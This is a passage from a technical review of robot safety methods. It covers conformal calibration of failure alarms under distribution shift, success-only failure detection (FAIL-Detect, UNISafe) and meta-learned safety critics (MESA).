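The ranking argument assumes that the past failures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. Neighbouring steps from one fall don't count as separate examples, so Luo and colleagues take only one trajectory from each driving scene. Failures can be more or less common in the calibration data than in use, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples. A designer can therefore collect failures on purpose, as long as they are the same kind as those that occur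 in use.

A robot's failures soon change as it learns. Suppose 19 early falls all had predicted risks between 0.5 and 0.95, so the alarm's threshold is 0.5 and its stated miss rate is 5%. The policy then learns to avoid these falls. The remaining falls are unusual slips with a predicted risk of 0.2, so the alarm misses all of them.

The filter also biases the record of failures, which contains only the falls it didn't prevent. If the recovery policy always works, every recorded fall had a predicted risk below the threshold, so a designer who recalibrates on these falls lowers the threshold. Repeated recalibration lowers it until the filter blocks nearly everything. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by defining a dangerous situation as one that would turn out badly without a warning. But after an intervention, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, and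 Luo and colleagues leave the effect of warnings on the data to future work.

Several recent papers try to restore the guarantee. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with robots among pedestrians. The robot sets its safe distance using data on how people have moved, but people react to the new distance, which makes the data out of date. The method updates the policy in rounds and widens the conformal margin to allow for the reaction. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a stable margin, one that still fits how people behave once the robot uses it.

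*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the prediction-error threshold after each policy update. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 m and the update can change the error by at most 0.1 m, the next policy uses 0.4 m. The method requires a known limit on how much a policy change can alter the error. If the limit is loose, the robot has to be very cautious or learn in small steps.

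Another approach limits the policy itself. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a new one that earns more reward. It caps how many times as often the new policy may choose any action as the safe one does. If the safe policy causes a violation 1% of the time and the cap is 3, the new policy's violation rate can't exceed 3%. The method usually allows a higher cap than this worst-case bound would, because it estimates the new policy's violation rate by reweighting the safe policy's data.

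The method starts with a cautious cap and raises it step by step, stopping before the estimated risk plus a safety margin first exceeds the limit. Choosing the highest cap that seems safe would favour caps whose risk the data happens to underestimate. When the robot or program acts, it samples possible actions and rejects some so that the actions it takes stay within the cap.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, not on robots. A robot's action changes the states it reaches next, so the ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios for its steps. If each action is 5% more likely under the new policy, the ratio after 100 steps is about 130. Their guarantee also concerns the average over repeated uses of the method. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims to show that a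 particular deployed policy is likely to be safe, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large amounts of data.

### Calibrating on successes

Some robots have no recorded failures. For instance, a policy that imitates human demonstrations usually learns only from successful ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats failure as a departure from familiar behaviour. Its system, FAIL-Detect, scores how unusual each moment is and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

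Their best score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise of a standard size. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce a larger noise vector, and the score is that vector's squared length. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold for each moment of the task, since some stages naturally vary more than others. A new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with a stated probability, such as 95%.

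Because the calibration data contains only successes, the guarantee limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. Luo and colleagues calibrate on failures, so their guarantee limits the rate of missed failures instead.

Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection and clearance rates, which is 50% for random guessing. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures use the best score for each setting, so someone who must pick one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. The alarms often matched visible events, such as a part slipping out of the gripper. The score took about 0.04 seconds to compute, while a rival method that compares 256 sampled plans took 1.45 seconds and was too slow for the real robots.

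The false alarm guarantee did not hold when conditions changed. On a real robot that folds towels, Xu and colleagues started with a crumpled towel and added an unfamiliar spatula. On another task, they used a towel in a new colour. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most of the scores they tried flagged too many runs, and some flagged nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but someone has to notice the change and collect those runs. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

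FAIL-Detect raises an alarm but doesn't choose a safer action. UNISafe, the filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, does both. It extends the original latent safety filters by treating unfamiliar situations as a second kind of failure. The reachability calculation then finds the states from which the robot can't avoid ending up in one kind of failure or the other, so the filter can intervene before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation.

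UNISafe detects unfamiliar situations by training several networks to predict the next latent state. It takes the uncertainty of their combined prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If every network predicts that a block will land somewhere within the same 10 cm, the difference is zero, because the uncertainty comes from chance. If each confidently predicts a different spot, the difference is large, because the networks lack data. The check covers the state and action together, because a wrongly predicted state can look familiar and safe.

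Conformal prediction sets the uncertainty threshold from held-out trajectories of familiar behaviour. As in FAIL-Detect, this limits how often the filter rejects familiar behaviour, but it doesn't limit how often the filter misses something new. The filter prevented failures in simulation and on a real arm, including during a game of Jenga in which a person controlled the robot. But a robot that treats unfamiliar actions as failures never collects data on them, so they stay unfamiliar. False alarms like the one at the narrow gap can therefore cover whole regions that are safe but were missing from the training data.

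### Adapting to a changed robot

When the robot itself changes, its predictor has to relearn which behaviour is dangerous, ideally from few new failures. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) prepares a safety critic for this using meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly.

Suppose the records come from some robots with good brakes and others with worn ones. If the sensors don't show the state of the brakes, a critic trained on all the records together learns a compromise that is wrong for both. MESA instead minimises the average over robots of

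L_i(ψ − α∇L_i(ψ))

where ψ stands for the critic's weights, L_i is its loss on the data from robot i and α is the step size. The expression inside the brackets is the critic after one update on that robot's data. Training therefore looks for weights that become accurate after a small correction, even if they aren't accurate before it. The critic then adapts to the new robot with a small dataset and continues to learn while it runs Recovery RL's filter.

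The tests covered five simulated tasks. In two of them, a running robot lost power in one joint, and in another, the pole on a cart was longer than any in the training data. MESA had up to 50% fewer violations than earlier methods and performed the tasks about as well. Its advantage was largest on the running robots. On the two navigation tasks, a critic trained on all the records together did almost as well, probably because the safe routes hardly changed. MESA also did better than that critic when a joint lost only part of its power, although MESA's training data contained only complete losses.

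The adapted critic starts out pessimistic because its training data contains many violations. This prevents early accidents, and new experience should then lower the risk estimates, but only if the filter allows enough of the actions whose risk the critic overestimates.

MESA still needs examples of failure from the changed robot. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, the adaptation data contained 40,000 transitions from a policy that moved at random, and about 2,400 of them included a violation. A quarter of that data, or ten episodes, worked nearly as well, but performance dropped with an eighth. The reported violation counts leave out the violations that occurred while this data was collected. Those did no harm in simulation, but a real robot that had just lost power in a joint would have to move at random for ten episodes before its filter was ready.
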